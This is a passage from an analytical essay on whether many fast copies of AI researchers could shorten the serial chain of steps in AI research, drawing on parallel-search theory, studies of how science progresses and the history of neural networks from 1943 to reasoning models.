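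Small experiments could avoid most of this delay if their results held for large models. Writing the code takes up much of the time in small experiments, so AI labour could make them far more plentiful. But the five AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed in 2024 disagreed about how far the results would hold. One said that some methods work only in large models. For example, training on people's ratings of a model's answers works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. The researchers guessed that AI progress in an imaginary company with 900 times the usual amount of thinking would be only 2 to 20 times as fast.

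*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes the same point about efficiency in general. Some innovations bring larger gains the more computation a training run uses, so they can look modest in small trials and be hard to recognise until a laboratory has used a lot of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a handful of such innovations might account for much of the measured gain in efficiency, in which case the most valuable ideas are also the hardest to test with little computing power.

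Critics of this view reply that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a large improvement even at very small scale. They add that gains which grow with scale are not a problem if researchers can predict the growth. A careful series of small runs could in principle show that a method will improve a large model even if it makes a small one slightly worse.

The same disagreement came up in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. One commenter asked whether anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models through experiments on models of GPT-2's size, which may be too weak to learn such things. One of the essay's authors suggested that an automated company could build smaller final models. It might aim for a training run of about 10^25 operations, small enough that it could run many experiments near full scale. This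 would mean giving up a factor of about a thousand in training computation, which he equated to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, but the company could soon make up the loss if its researchers worked fast enough. He said he had little confidence in this reasoning.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as central to the debate about rapid AI progress. Economic data haven't settled it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well research labour can replace computing power at AI companies. The two replace each other easily in the basic model, but labour can hardly replace computing power at all in a version that allows for the growing cost of experiments at the largest scale. The data are limited, and the two versions have opposite implications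 for a company with a million AI researchers and a fixed supply of chips. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* still described the evidence as mixed.

Small trials are probably less informative in a new paradigm than in deep learning, because nobody yet knows how the new paradigm's results change with scale. Researchers would have to run some large experiments to find out which small ones to trust. Better judgement would reduce the number of experiments that have to run one after another. The interviewed researchers mentioned stopping unpromising runs early, catching subtle bugs and making every experiment as informative as today's best. More copies of the AI researchers would help only if there were spare chips to test several possible next steps at once.

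### Generations of researchers

Soares thinks some delays last for decades because of the way people learn a field. He argues that researchers often build a technical subject around slightly wrong concepts. A younger generation then learns enough of the subject to see what is wrong and is still young enough to find another approach. He sees this pattern in the histories of mathematical analysis and quantum physics, among others. A field that needed three such generational changes would struggle to complete them in five years, however many people it employed.

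The physicist Max Planck made a similar claim, that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. It identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compared the small fields they had worked in with similar fields whose leading scientists had not died.

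After such a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the field. Everyone else published nearly 9% more, which fully offset the collaborators' decline within five years. The newcomers published about 38% more papers that would rank in the most-cited 1%, but no more little-cited papers. They worked on the field's main topics, but they drew on different literature and mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work.

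The extra papers came mainly from people in other fields, who had apparently been unwilling to challenge a leading figure. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep others out. However, fewer outsiders entered a field if the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. The outsiders could have done much of this work earlier, so the delay was not strictly caused by one research step depending on another, although it would look that way in a chronology.

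The study gives only limited support to Soares's idea. It covers ordinary research within an established framework, and Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying the results to fields organised differently. They also note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. And an increase in papers after a star's death doesn't show how many years the star's presence had delayed the field.

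AI researchers could remove part of this delay because they have no careers to protect. A laboratory can instruct a thousand copies of one to challenge the accepted view without waiting for anyone to retire. But people still set the research priorities at companies such as OpenAI, so their loyalties can still determine which challenges get computing power.

But a fresh copy of an existing model is not a new generation in Soares's sense, because it has the same parameters as the other copies and therefore the same habits of thought. Running the copies faster would only let them repeat those habits sooner. A newly trained model might think differently, and if training takes three months, new generations of AI researchers could arrive about a hundred times as fast as human generations, which are roughly 25 years apart. That would help only if the new model differed from the old one in the right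 way, and a model trained on the same scientific literature may well pick up the same slightly wrong concepts. Developers would have to vary the training on purpose, as Trammell expects them to do eventually.

### Chips, data and instruments

In 1911, Einstein predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend the light of stars behind it. Astronomers could test this only during a total solar eclipse. Rain ruined their attempts in Brazil in 1912, and clouds and the outbreak of the First World War ruined those of 1914. Arthur Eddington announced a successful measurement after the eclipse of May 1919. More expeditions would have improved the chance of a clear sky at each eclipse, but they couldn't have made the next eclipse come sooner. The delay was lucky for Einstein, because his 1911 figure was only half the correct one. He still finished the theory in 1915, but the evidence that made it famous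 came later than it might have.

Computing research has often had to wait for hardware. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that some research ideas succeed because they suit the hardware and software of their time, not because they are better than the alternatives. One of her examples is Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s but never completed it, partly because its components were hard to make precisely enough. Engineers did not build general-purpose electronic computers until about a century later. Neural networks have since benefited in a similar way from chips designed for video games.

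If Hooker is right, researchers can complete every step within their own field and still have to wait for another industry. Automated researchers could shorten the design of a new chip, but a manufacturer would still need time to build and equip a factory. A million copies of an automated researcher that tested ideas on today's AI chips would mostly select ideas that run well on those chips. A new paradigm that needed different hardware would look slow and expensive in every one of their experiments, though a researcher with better judgement might estimate how well it would work on a chip that doesn't exist yet.

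Data can also come from outside the field. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* describes software progress as getting the same capabilities from less computing power and less data, so it need not depend on an ever larger supply of data. It could still depend on better data, which AI developers now get from people, by filtering what they have written or by paying experts to demonstrate tasks. Once AI systems surpass people, this source runs out, and the systems have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through scored trial and error, can already produce data of superhuman quality.

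That answer works best in subjects such as programming, where a computer can check the results. One of the AI researchers in Forethought's interviews pointed out that robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors all need data from the physical world, which arrives much more slowly than AI systems could think. The researcher suggested using much of that thinking to design laboratories that give faster feedback. These would take a long time to set up but would then shorten every later experiment.

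### Putting the results together

Dividing a project among more people creates additional work, because someone has to fit the pieces together. Fred Brooks managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s and drew a famous lesson from it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop their own work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. In a team of n people, each person can talk to n − 1 others. Counting each pair once gives

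n(n − 1)/2

possible channels of communication. Ten people have 45 channels and a hundred have 4,950. A million would have about 500 billion.

Large organisations avoid most of these channels by having a hierarchy. If every coordinator is responsible for ten researchers or ten lower-ranking coordinators, a million researchers need only about 1.1 million channels. But a discovery then has to pass through six levels of coordinators to reach the top, and a coordinator at any level may fail to see its importance. Combining results is therefore also a chain of dependent steps. Having ten times as many researchers adds only one level to the chain, but adding researchers never makes it shorter.

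AI copies avoid some of Brooks's problem, because they share code and experiment logs and nobody has to stop work to train a new one. One researcher Forethought interviewed expected large gains from this kind of coordination. In human companies, the researcher said, executives can become information bottlenecks, and parts of the organisation may pursue questionable aims. Copies with the same parameters might have fewer such conflicts. But the researcher also suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments, which companies manage to run despite these problems.

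Copies with access to a log of results still have to read it. If a million copies each wrote one page of results a day, a copy that read a thousand pages a day would see only 0.1% of them. The copies also have to avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and decide which directions deserve more effort. Trammell counts all this as work that limits how many researchers, including AI systems, can be useful at once. Faster copies would finish this work sooner, and copies with better judgement would waste less effort on results that don't matter.

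### What would shorten each delay

The table assumes that the supply of chips stays the same. "Better judgement" means choosing better questions, experiments and interpretations.

| Reason for waiting | More copies | Higher serial speed | Better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question needs an earlier idea | A little, by catching errors and trying several lines of thought | Yes, almost in proportion if no experiments are needed | Yes, by avoiding wrong turns, but the ideas still have to come in order |
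| An experiment is still running | Only if there are chips to spare for testing several next steps at once | Only the thinking between experiments | Yes, through fewer, smaller and more informative experiments |
| Researchers keep to old habits | They can ignore careers and reputations, but they share the habits of their model | No | Yes, if it includes doubting the accepted framework |
| The work needs chips, data or instruments from outside | Only the design work | Only the design work | Partly, through methods that need less of what is scarce |
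| Someone has to combine the results | No, and too many copies make it harder | Yes, for reading and merging | Yes, through less duplication and better selection |

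## What parallel search can and cannot buy

A laboratory that runs many experiments at once has to choose them all before it knows any of their results. Computer scientists call such a batch a round, and they have studied for decades how many rounds a search needs when each round can be very large. The number varies widely between problems. Some searches that take one person forty rounds take a million people only two, while others still take forty.

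### Two puzzles

Suppose a list contains a trillion numbers in increasing order, and someone wants to find one of them. A person who can look up one entry per round starts in the middle, sees which half must contain the number, and repeats. After 40 rounds only one entry is left. A thousand people can look up a thousand evenly spaced entries at once, which cuts the list into 1,001 pieces, so they need four rounds. A million people need two. Snir (1985), in *On Parallel Searching*, showed that no method does better. With n entries in the list and p lookups per round, the worst case takes at least

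log(n + 1) / log(p + 1)

rounds. Even in this favourable case, a million people are only twenty times as fast as one, and they make two million lookups where one person makes forty.

The gain also depends on fast communication, because after each round every processor needs to receive the location of the next piece of the list to search. Snir proved that if only one processor at a time can read a given piece of memory, passing on this information takes so long that it cancels almost all of the gain for a long list. Copies of an AI model that can all read the same log at once are closer to the favourable case, where many processors can read the same memory simultaneously.

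The second puzzle has 40 tables, each with a trillion entries in no particular order. The first entry of the first table gives the position to read in the second table, the entry there gives the position to read in the third, and so on. One person again needs 40 rounds. A million people could read a million entries of the second table in advance, but they would have a one in a million chance of reading the right one.

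Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing*, calculated what it costs to save rounds in this puzzle. With k tables of m entries each, a method that is certain to finish within d rounds needs

(k − d)m + d

lookups. Each round saved costs m − 1 extra lookups, because the cheapest way to skip a step is to read a whole table. A million people can't do this with a trillion entries per table. But if each table had only 1,000 entries, they could read all forty tables in the first round and then follow the chain without any further lookups.

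Both puzzles take one person forty steps, so the length of a past search doesn't show whether a crowd could have shortened it. Research involves both kinds of step. An engineer choosing how large the adjustments to a neural network should be during training knows the plausible range in advance and can test a thousand values at once. Einstein's step from the equivalence principle to curved geometry was more like following a pointer.

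### Comparing known options

Much of the work of maturing a paradigm is comparing options that researchers can already list, such as several designs for the same component. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines. Each option gives a noisy reward, and researchers have to find the best one by trying them.

Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, asked how much faster K agents can find the best option than one agent can, if they share results only between rounds. With R rounds and a fixed deadline, they can achieve a speedup of roughly K^((R − 1)/R). For a million agents, leaving out logarithmic factors, this gives:

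| Rounds | Speedup with a million agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 32,000 |
| 14 | 370,000 |

Agents that work for only one round get no speedup, because they never pool their results. To get nearly the full speedup, they need about as many rounds as the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is about 14 for a million agents. Tao and colleagues proved that the number of rounds can't be much smaller. If the agents must reach a set level of confidence instead of meeting a deadline, they need more rounds the closer the two best options are.

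A related problem comes from clinical trials, where every patient who gets the worse treatment is a loss. In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019), Gao, Han and colleagues analysed a simple method that tries all the remaining options equally often in each batch, then drops the ones that are clearly worse. In the worst case, the loss over T trials in M batches grows as T^(1/(2 − 2^(1 − M))). For a million trials, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the loss is 10,000 with two batches, 2,700 with three and 1,600 with four. Choosing each trial using the results of all the earlier ones would reduce the loss only to 1,000.

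These results are very encouraging for a laboratory that has many copies of an AI researcher but time for only a few successive rounds of experiments. But they assume that somebody has already listed the options and that each can be tried without waiting for the results of the others.

Some problems that seem to need a long chain of steps also turn out not to. Suppose a city wants to place sensors so that they cover as much ground as possible. Each new sensor adds less than the one before, because their areas overlap. An obvious method places the best sensor first, then the best addition to it, and so on. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, report that until shortly before they wrote, the best methods for a large class of such problems needed a number of rounds proportional to the number of items to choose from. New algorithms then reached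 solutions of similar quality in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of items. For a million items, that reduces the number of rounds from roughly a million to roughly twenty. The older methods had needed the long chain even though the problem didn't require it. Some long chains of steps in the history of a science may also have been unnecessary.

### Searching without a map

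Balkanski and Singer's own result was much less favourable to parallel work. It concerns finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface, possibly with sharp creases, in a space with very many dimensions. The searcher can choose any point and learn the height and slope there. The standard method, gradient descent, checks one point at a time and moves downhill.

Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019) recount in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* that Arkadi Nemirovski introduced a parallel version of this problem in 1994, in which the searcher can query many points per round. His construction shows that for roughly the first d^(1/3) rounds, where d is the number of dimensions, no parallel method does significantly better than gradient descent, which makes one query per round. This holds even if the number of queries per round grows as any fixed power of d. Balkanski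 and Singer proved a similar theorem 24 years later without knowing about Nemirovski's, an example of how parallel researchers can duplicate work. Bubeck and colleagues then extended the limit to about √d rounds. With a million dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors, the two limits are 100 and 1,000 rounds.

The proofs use surfaces that a searcher can only learn in sequence. Nemirovski's surface is made of many sloping planes, each facing in a random direction unknown to the searcher, who can see only the highest plane at any point. The planes are numbered, and each sits slightly lower than the one before. In a space with very many dimensions, almost any point the searcher picks is nearly at right angles to all the directions still unknown. The planes therefore differ in height there mainly because of their numbering, so the next plane in the sequence hides all the later ones. Even a million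 queries in the same round would reveal only that plane, so the searcher learns one direction per round.

Beyond about √d rounds, parallel queries do help, but at a high price. Bubeck and colleagues designed a method that needs about d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds to get within ε of the lowest height, where gradient descent needs 1/ε². With a million dimensions and an ε of 0.01, that is roughly 2,200 rounds compared with 10,000. By their formula for the total number of queries, however, the faster method would make about 20 trillion of them. (Both figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors.)

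These surfaces were designed to be as difficult as possible, and real problems need not be as hard. Balkanski and Singer note that parallel work does help when the height is a sum of many terms that separate processors can handle, as with a neural network's error over its training examples. Still, the theorems show that a search can stay serial even when every searcher may look anywhere at any time. It is enough that each discovery stays hidden until the previous one is made and that there are too many directions to try them all. A field that lacks its core concept may well be like this, whereas a field with an agreed method and a list of candidate improvements looks more like a bandit problem.

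### Inherently serial problems

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a general definition of problems that parallel work does little to speed up. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) introduces it with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different blanks at the same time. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so adding people helps little, even if the puzzle takes no more total work than a stack of easy ones.

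A problem counts as parallel if the number of steps it takes grows only as a power of the logarithm of its size, given a number of processors that grows as a fixed power of the size. Otherwise it is inherently serial. One example of a serial problem is predicting a much later row of Rule 110, a fixed table of eight rules that sets each cell's next colour, black or white, from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so a general shortcut to a much later row would also be a shortcut for every other computation. Billiard balls that bounce off one another and off walls can also imitate a computer.

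Liu and colleagues hypothesize that for many important tasks in machine learning, more parallel computation is not enough and progress requires more serial computation. They apply this to physical simulation, planning and mathematical reasoning, among other things. Part of their evidence on mathematics comes from *L1* (2025), which compared one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote among several chains. For the same total amount of generated text, voting was almost always worse, although it improved some models by more than 10%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks that require a model to carry out many steps without error. It also cites work in which voting was highly competitive in mathematics and common-sense reasoning, so the evidence on mathematics is mixed.

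*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze in which one long attempt has an extreme advantage over many short ones. Each junction connects to the next by two paths, one twice as long as the other, and a walker can't tell in advance which is shorter. A walker allowed slightly more than twice the steps of the shortest route will almost certainly get through. If the limit is slightly less than one and a half times the steps of the shortest route, a single walker hardly does better than chance, and the number of walkers needed for a majority vote to succeed grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

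But those walkers never talk to one another. If a handful of walkers split up at every junction and regrouped as soon as one reached the next, they would get through in about the time the shortest route takes. The result is therefore a much stronger argument against running a million isolated copies from start to finish than against running a million copies that share what they find.

The theory of inherently serial problems also applies less to science than it may seem to. Liu and colleagues point out that it concerns the worst case, and that a parallel method may solve most cases that arise in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough. Predicting the exact position of every molecule in a gas would require following vast numbers of collisions, but physicists can calculate the pressure without following any of them. A new theory often succeeds by finding such a shortcut.

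Even an "inherently serial" problem can gain a lot from parallel work. Suppose a problem takes one processor a million steps and many processors a thousand. Despite the thousandfold speedup, it could still count as inherently serial if the number of parallel steps keeps growing as the square root of the problem's size. The term also assumes that some problems with reasonably fast solutions have no fast parallel ones, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. And it applies to problems that someone can state precisely, which nobody can do for the development of an unknown paradigm.

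### Starting later steps on a guess

A laboratory doesn't have to wait for a result before preparing for it. Suppose each experiment has b plausible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. One team runs the current experiment, b teams start the possible next ones, b² teams start the ones after that, and so on. To run k dependent steps at the same time, the laboratory needs

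1 + b + b² + … + b^(k − 1)

teams, which is always less than b^k. When the results come in, it keeps the k experiments that lie on the true path and throws the rest away.

Under the b^k rule, a million teams can cover six steps at once if each step has ten plausible outcomes, or twelve steps if each has three. Twenty three-month experiments, which would take five years in sequence, would then take a year in groups of six or six months in groups of twelve. This is a large gain for work that looks completely serial, but it assumes that the true outcome is always among those the teams prepared for and that the laboratory has enough chips to run hundreds of thousands of three-month experiments in parallel.

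The number of plausible outcomes also explains why the two puzzles differ. A lookup in the sorted list has two outcomes, left or right, so a million people can cover about twenty lookups in one round and finish all forty in two rounds. A lookup in one of the large tables has a trillion outcomes, so a million people can't cover even one lookup in a round.

Better judgement makes copies of AI researchers more valuable. With ten plausible outcomes per step, covering twelve steps would take more than a hundred billion teams. If researchers can rule out seven of the ten outcomes in advance, fewer than a million teams can cover the same twelve steps. Adding copies without improving judgement extends the search only a little, since each further step multiplies the number of teams needed by b, the number of plausible outcomes per step.

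Statisticians have tried this on an algorithm that steps through possible explanations of some data, accepting or rejecting each proposed move. Each decision creates two branches, and Angelino, Kohler and colleagues (2014) explain in *Accelerating MCMC via Parallel Predictive Prefetching* that using 64 processors to cover every branch would make the algorithm at most six times as fast. They used quick approximate calculations to predict which moves the algorithm would accept, and assigned the processors to the most likely branches. Early in a run, the speedup was nearly proportional to the number of processors, up to all 64. Later, as the predictions became harder, it fell back towards the logarithm of the number of processors.

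A laboratory could also work ahead only on the most likely outcome at each step. Angelino and colleagues describe an earlier method that always assumes the next move will be rejected. If the algorithm accepts 23% of moves, this method can be at most 4.3 times as fast on average, however many processors it has, because 1/0.23 is about 4.3. By the same arithmetic, researchers who predicted 90% of their results correctly could work up to ten times as fast, and those who predicted 99% up to a hundred times. But an experiment whose result researchers can predict with 99% confidence is hardly worth running. The results that open up a new paradigm are presumably among the hardest to predict, so guessing ahead probably saves more time on the routine work between them.

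AI agents already use a simple form of guessing ahead. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) had a fast model guess the response an agent was waiting for, so that the next action could start early. In chess, for example, one player prepared replies to the other's likely moves. The guesses predicted up to 55% of next actions correctly, and the agents finished up to 20% sooner. If a guess is right with probability p and takes no time, the saving on a long task is p/(1 + p), so guessing one step ahead can never save more than half the time. Making k independent guesses raises the chance that at least one is right from p to 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3, ten guesses raise the saving from 23% to 49%, and any number of further guesses would add less than one percentage point. To save more, the agents would have to guess several steps ahead.

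### The best of many attempts

Copies can also all attempt the same step, and the laboratory then keeps the best result. This is called best-of-N, where N is the number of attempts. It doesn't shorten the step directly, but the project may need fewer steps if each result is better.

If the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution, the expected best of 100 attempts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. For 10,000 attempts it is about 3.9, and for a million about 4.9. Going from 100 attempts to a million, a 10,000-fold increase, therefore slightly less than doubles the best attempt's expected lead over the average.

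These figures are for independent attempts, which copies of one model can't provide. Let ρ be the correlation between the quality of any two attempts. Each attempt's deviation from the average then has a shared part, with a fraction ρ of the variance, and an individual part, with the remaining 1 − ρ. Choosing the best attempt takes advantage of only the individual part, so the expected gain is √(1 − ρ) times the gain from independent attempts. The table gives the expected gain in standard deviations.

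| Attempts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

With a correlation of 0.9, a million copies gain only as much as ten independent researchers would. Nobody knows the correlation for AI systems working on a new paradigm.

The laboratory also has to recognise the best attempt. If its assessments have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the expected gain is half what it would be with perfect assessments. A million independent attempts would then have an expected gain of 2.4 standard deviations, slightly less than a hundred attempts assessed perfectly.

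Making many attempts helps far more if a few attempts are vastly better than the rest. Suppose the chance that an attempt is worth at least x times some minimum value is 1/x². The expected best of 100 attempts is then about 18 times the minimum, and the expected best of a million is about 1,800 times the minimum. If a few exceptional experiments account for most AI progress, as one of Forethought's interviewees suspected, this kind of distribution fits research better than a normal one. Measurements on AI agents can show which distribution fits a particular task.

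Attempts may also differ in how long they take. Suppose a problem takes thirty years on average, and a thousand teams each try a different approach. If every approach takes exactly thirty years, the thousand teams finish no sooner than one. If each team instead has the same small chance of a breakthrough every day, the first success comes after about eleven days on average. If every approach needs ten years of groundwork and then an average of twenty more years of waiting for a lucky breakthrough, the first success comes after about ten years and a week. Parallel attempts can remove nearly all the waiting that is due to luck, but none of the groundwork that every approach requires. The benefit of a million copies therefore depends on how long the fastest possible route takes, and the average duration of past projects is weak evidence of that.

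In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson observed that early estimates of a design's cost and performance are unreliable but improve as work proceeds. It can therefore be cheaper overall to fund several designs through the early stages and then continue with the most promising. Nelson concluded that this makes most sense when the project aims at a large technical advance, developers learn a great deal from prototypes, and a few prototypes cost little compared with the whole project. A new AI paradigm meets the first condition. The other two depend on whether small, cheap trials reveal how a method will perform at full scale, which AI researchers dispute even for deep learning.

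*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) compares testing designs together with testing them one after another. Parallel testing is faster, but it takes more tests because developers can't use the result of one test to choose the next. Suppose one of a hundred designs works and each test takes a week. Testing them one by one takes about 50 tests and 50 weeks on average. Testing them all at once takes 100 tests and one week. Batches of ten take about 55 tests and five and a half weeks on average. The best plan depends on how much a test costs, how long it takes and what the developers already know. Large batches are better when tests are cheap and slow.

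Loch and colleagues also found that dividing a product into separate modules reduces the cost of testing. A design with ten parts and ten options for each has ten billion possible combinations. If engineers can test only complete designs, a million of them would need 10,000 rounds to try them all. If each part can be tested separately, a hundred engineers can try every option in one round.

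## What the history of neural networks shows

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron in 1943. The first reasoning models, language models that learn to work through a problem at length before answering, came out in 2024. The 81 years between them are only an upper limit on the serial depth of that path. Fourteen milestones are enough for a rough check of how much lower the true depth was, though someone else might choose different ones.

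### From the artificial neuron to backpropagation

McCulloch and Pitts's neuron of 1943 adds up its inputs and switches on when the total passes a threshold, but it couldn't learn. Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 also used threshold units, and it learned by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how much each input counts. The 1943 neuron may not have been a necessary first step towards this. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) points out that the method of least squares, which Legendre published in 1805, is mathematically the same as a simple neural network that learns. The perceptron added a threshold to it. Schmidhuber worked on several of the later steps and disputes who deserves credit for others, so his account is more reliable on dates than on credit. Part of the fifteen-year gap between the neuron and the perceptron was probably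 a wait for computers, which hardly existed in 1943.

Only the last layer of a perceptron learned. People had to design the features that fed into it by hand, which ruled out many tasks. For example, a network can't detect whether a row of on-off inputs is symmetrical by adding up evidence from each input, because no single input provides any. It needs hidden units between input and output, and training has to determine what they represent. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed how to train these units. Their network learned the symmetry task with only two of them.

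Their method, backpropagation, first runs the network forwards and measures the error E. It then works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how much E would change with each weight w. Finally it moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

Here ε sets the size of the adjustment. The method needs units whose output changes smoothly, because with a hard threshold, a small change in a weight usually makes no difference to the output.

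Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics behind backpropagation in 1970, sixteen years before Rumelhart and colleagues' 1986 paper. He presented it as a general way of computing derivatives, now called reverse-mode differentiation, and control engineers had used a precursor in 1960. None of this work depended on the perceptron. Paul Werbos proposed applying the method to neural networks in 1982. Rumelhart and colleagues don't cite Linnainmaa, and they note that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had found variants independently. Backpropagation therefore depended on the method but not on Linnainmaa's paper, since several people could reinvent the method once they wanted it.

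According to Schmidhuber, the relevant change by 1985 was that computing had become about 1,000 times cheaper than in 1970. He also shows that Rumelhart's paper wasn't the only path to training networks with many layers. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, trained such networks by adding one layer at a time. Two years later, Shun-Ichi Amari in Japan proposed training all the layers together, and his student Saito built a five-layer network that learned this way. Schmidhuber therefore rejects the common story that researchers abandoned neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969. If he is right, the English-speaking world was delayed partly because its researchers didn't know about or didn't use results that others already had. Copies of an AI researcher that share a log would lose less time this way.

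### The wait for computers and data

A convolutional network uses the same weights to detect small patterns at every position in an image, so it needs far fewer weights than a network that learns separate weights for each position. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced the basic design in 1979. Alex Waibel combined convolutions with backpropagation for speech in 1987, and by 1989, only three years after Rumelhart's paper, Le Cun's group at Bell Labs had a network that read handwritten postcodes. AlexNet, a convolutional network running on graphics chips, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin 23 years later, in 2012.

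In 2022, a programmer rebuilt the 1989 network, which had fewer than 10,000 weights and learned from 7,291 small images. The original had trained for three days on a workstation, and the copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop. He then added later techniques, such as a better measure of error and slightly shifted copies of the training images, which reduced the mistakes on about 2,000 test images from 82 to 32. These changes would have raised the training time in 1989 to nearly twelve days. Further techniques helped little, and he concluded that substantial progress would have required a larger network and a faster computer. So a million researchers in 1989 might have cut the errors by more than half within a few years, but they would then have had to wait for faster computers to make much more progress.

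In an online discussion, rahen argued that the field lacked the right concepts and datasets rather than computing power, and that hardly anyone tried because rule-based AI was dominant. Another user replied with a passage about LeNet-5, a larger network for reading characters. According to the passage, LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training in 1989 and more data than existed, so it "was therefore not even considered". This supports rahen's claim about datasets, but the long training time suggests that computing power was also an obstacle.

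Most of AlexNet's ingredients were already old when it was built. Its activation function, the simple rule that turns a unit's total input into an output, dates from 1969. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) cites deep learning as a case of Hooker's hardware lottery, because ideas from the 1950s and 1980s had to wait for suitable hardware, software and data. It also quotes the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, who recalls that backpropagation was "cool math that didn't really accomplish anything" for decades.

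Lack of interest probably delayed the final stage by a few years. Before 2010, many researchers thought that backpropagation could train a deep network only if the network had first learned from unlabelled data. That year, Dan Ciresan and others in Schmidhuber's group used graphics chips to train deep networks by backpropagation alone and set a record on a standard test of digit recognition. Others had trained shallow networks on graphics chips in 2004 and convolutional ones in 2006, so someone could have run Ciresan's experiment somewhat earlier, though they could hardly have run it in 1990.

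A separate line of work began because backpropagation worked badly in networks with many layers and in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Sepp Hochreiter explained why in 1991. The error signal is multiplied by another number at every step back, and if that number is usually below one, the signal shrinks towards zero. If each step halves the signal, less than a trillionth of it remains after fifty steps. In 1997, he and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with memory cells that carry the signal over many steps almost unchanged. This is the clearest case of one step depending on an earlier one, since they designed LSTM to fix the problem Hochreiter had identified. But very few people worked on the problem during those six years, and a larger group could have tried several solutions at once.

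### From AlexNet to reasoning models

After 2012, milestones came every two or three years. Translation systems in 2014 used recurrent networks that compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it. Attention let them use every word of the original and compute how much weight to give each one. Residual connections, introduced in 2015, add a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. This made it possible to train networks with more than a hundred layers.

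It's debatable whether residual connections needed LSTM to come first. Schmidhuber describes the residual network of 2015 as a special case of his group's highway network, which came out seven months earlier and adapted the idea behind LSTM. The residual network's inventors called the highway network concurrent work. Both networks rely on connections that skip layers, which Rumelhart and colleagues had already allowed in 1986. These connections had little use until researchers could train networks deep enough to need them.

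The transformer, introduced in 2017, combined attention with residual connections and dropped recurrence. During training it can process all the words of a text at once, which suits graphics chips. Since attention turned out not to need a recurrent network, perhaps researchers could have skipped LSTM altogether. Or they may have needed recurrent networks to arrive at attention, because those networks gave them the problem that attention solved. Einstein's flawed theory of 1913 may have played a similar role.

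In 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws that predict how a language model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. They measured the laws mainly on transformers, but the idea is older. At Bell Labs in 1993, testing one change to a network could take three weeks, so researchers there worked out how to predict the result from smaller training sets.

Training on human feedback, which OpenAI applied to GPT-3 in 2022, rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Researchers had tried the method on simulated robots and video games in 2017, the year of the transformer, but it couldn't produce a chatbot until there were capable language models to train. Reasoning models are rewarded mostly for answers that a computer can check. They came after human feedback but probably didn't need it, since in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one directly from a language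 model that had not been trained on human feedback.

### The longest chain

The table lists the fourteen milestones. The last two columns are judgements, and a historian could reasonably change several of them.

| Milestone | Built on | Was the earlier step necessary? | Main reasons for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold neuron (1943) | None of the others | | |
| Perceptron (1958) | Threshold neuron | Doubtful | Ideas, computing power |
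| Reverse-mode differentiation (1970) | None of the others | | |
| Backpropagation (1986) | Perceptron, reverse-mode differentiation | Yes, though people could reinvent the mathematics | Computing power, lack of interest |
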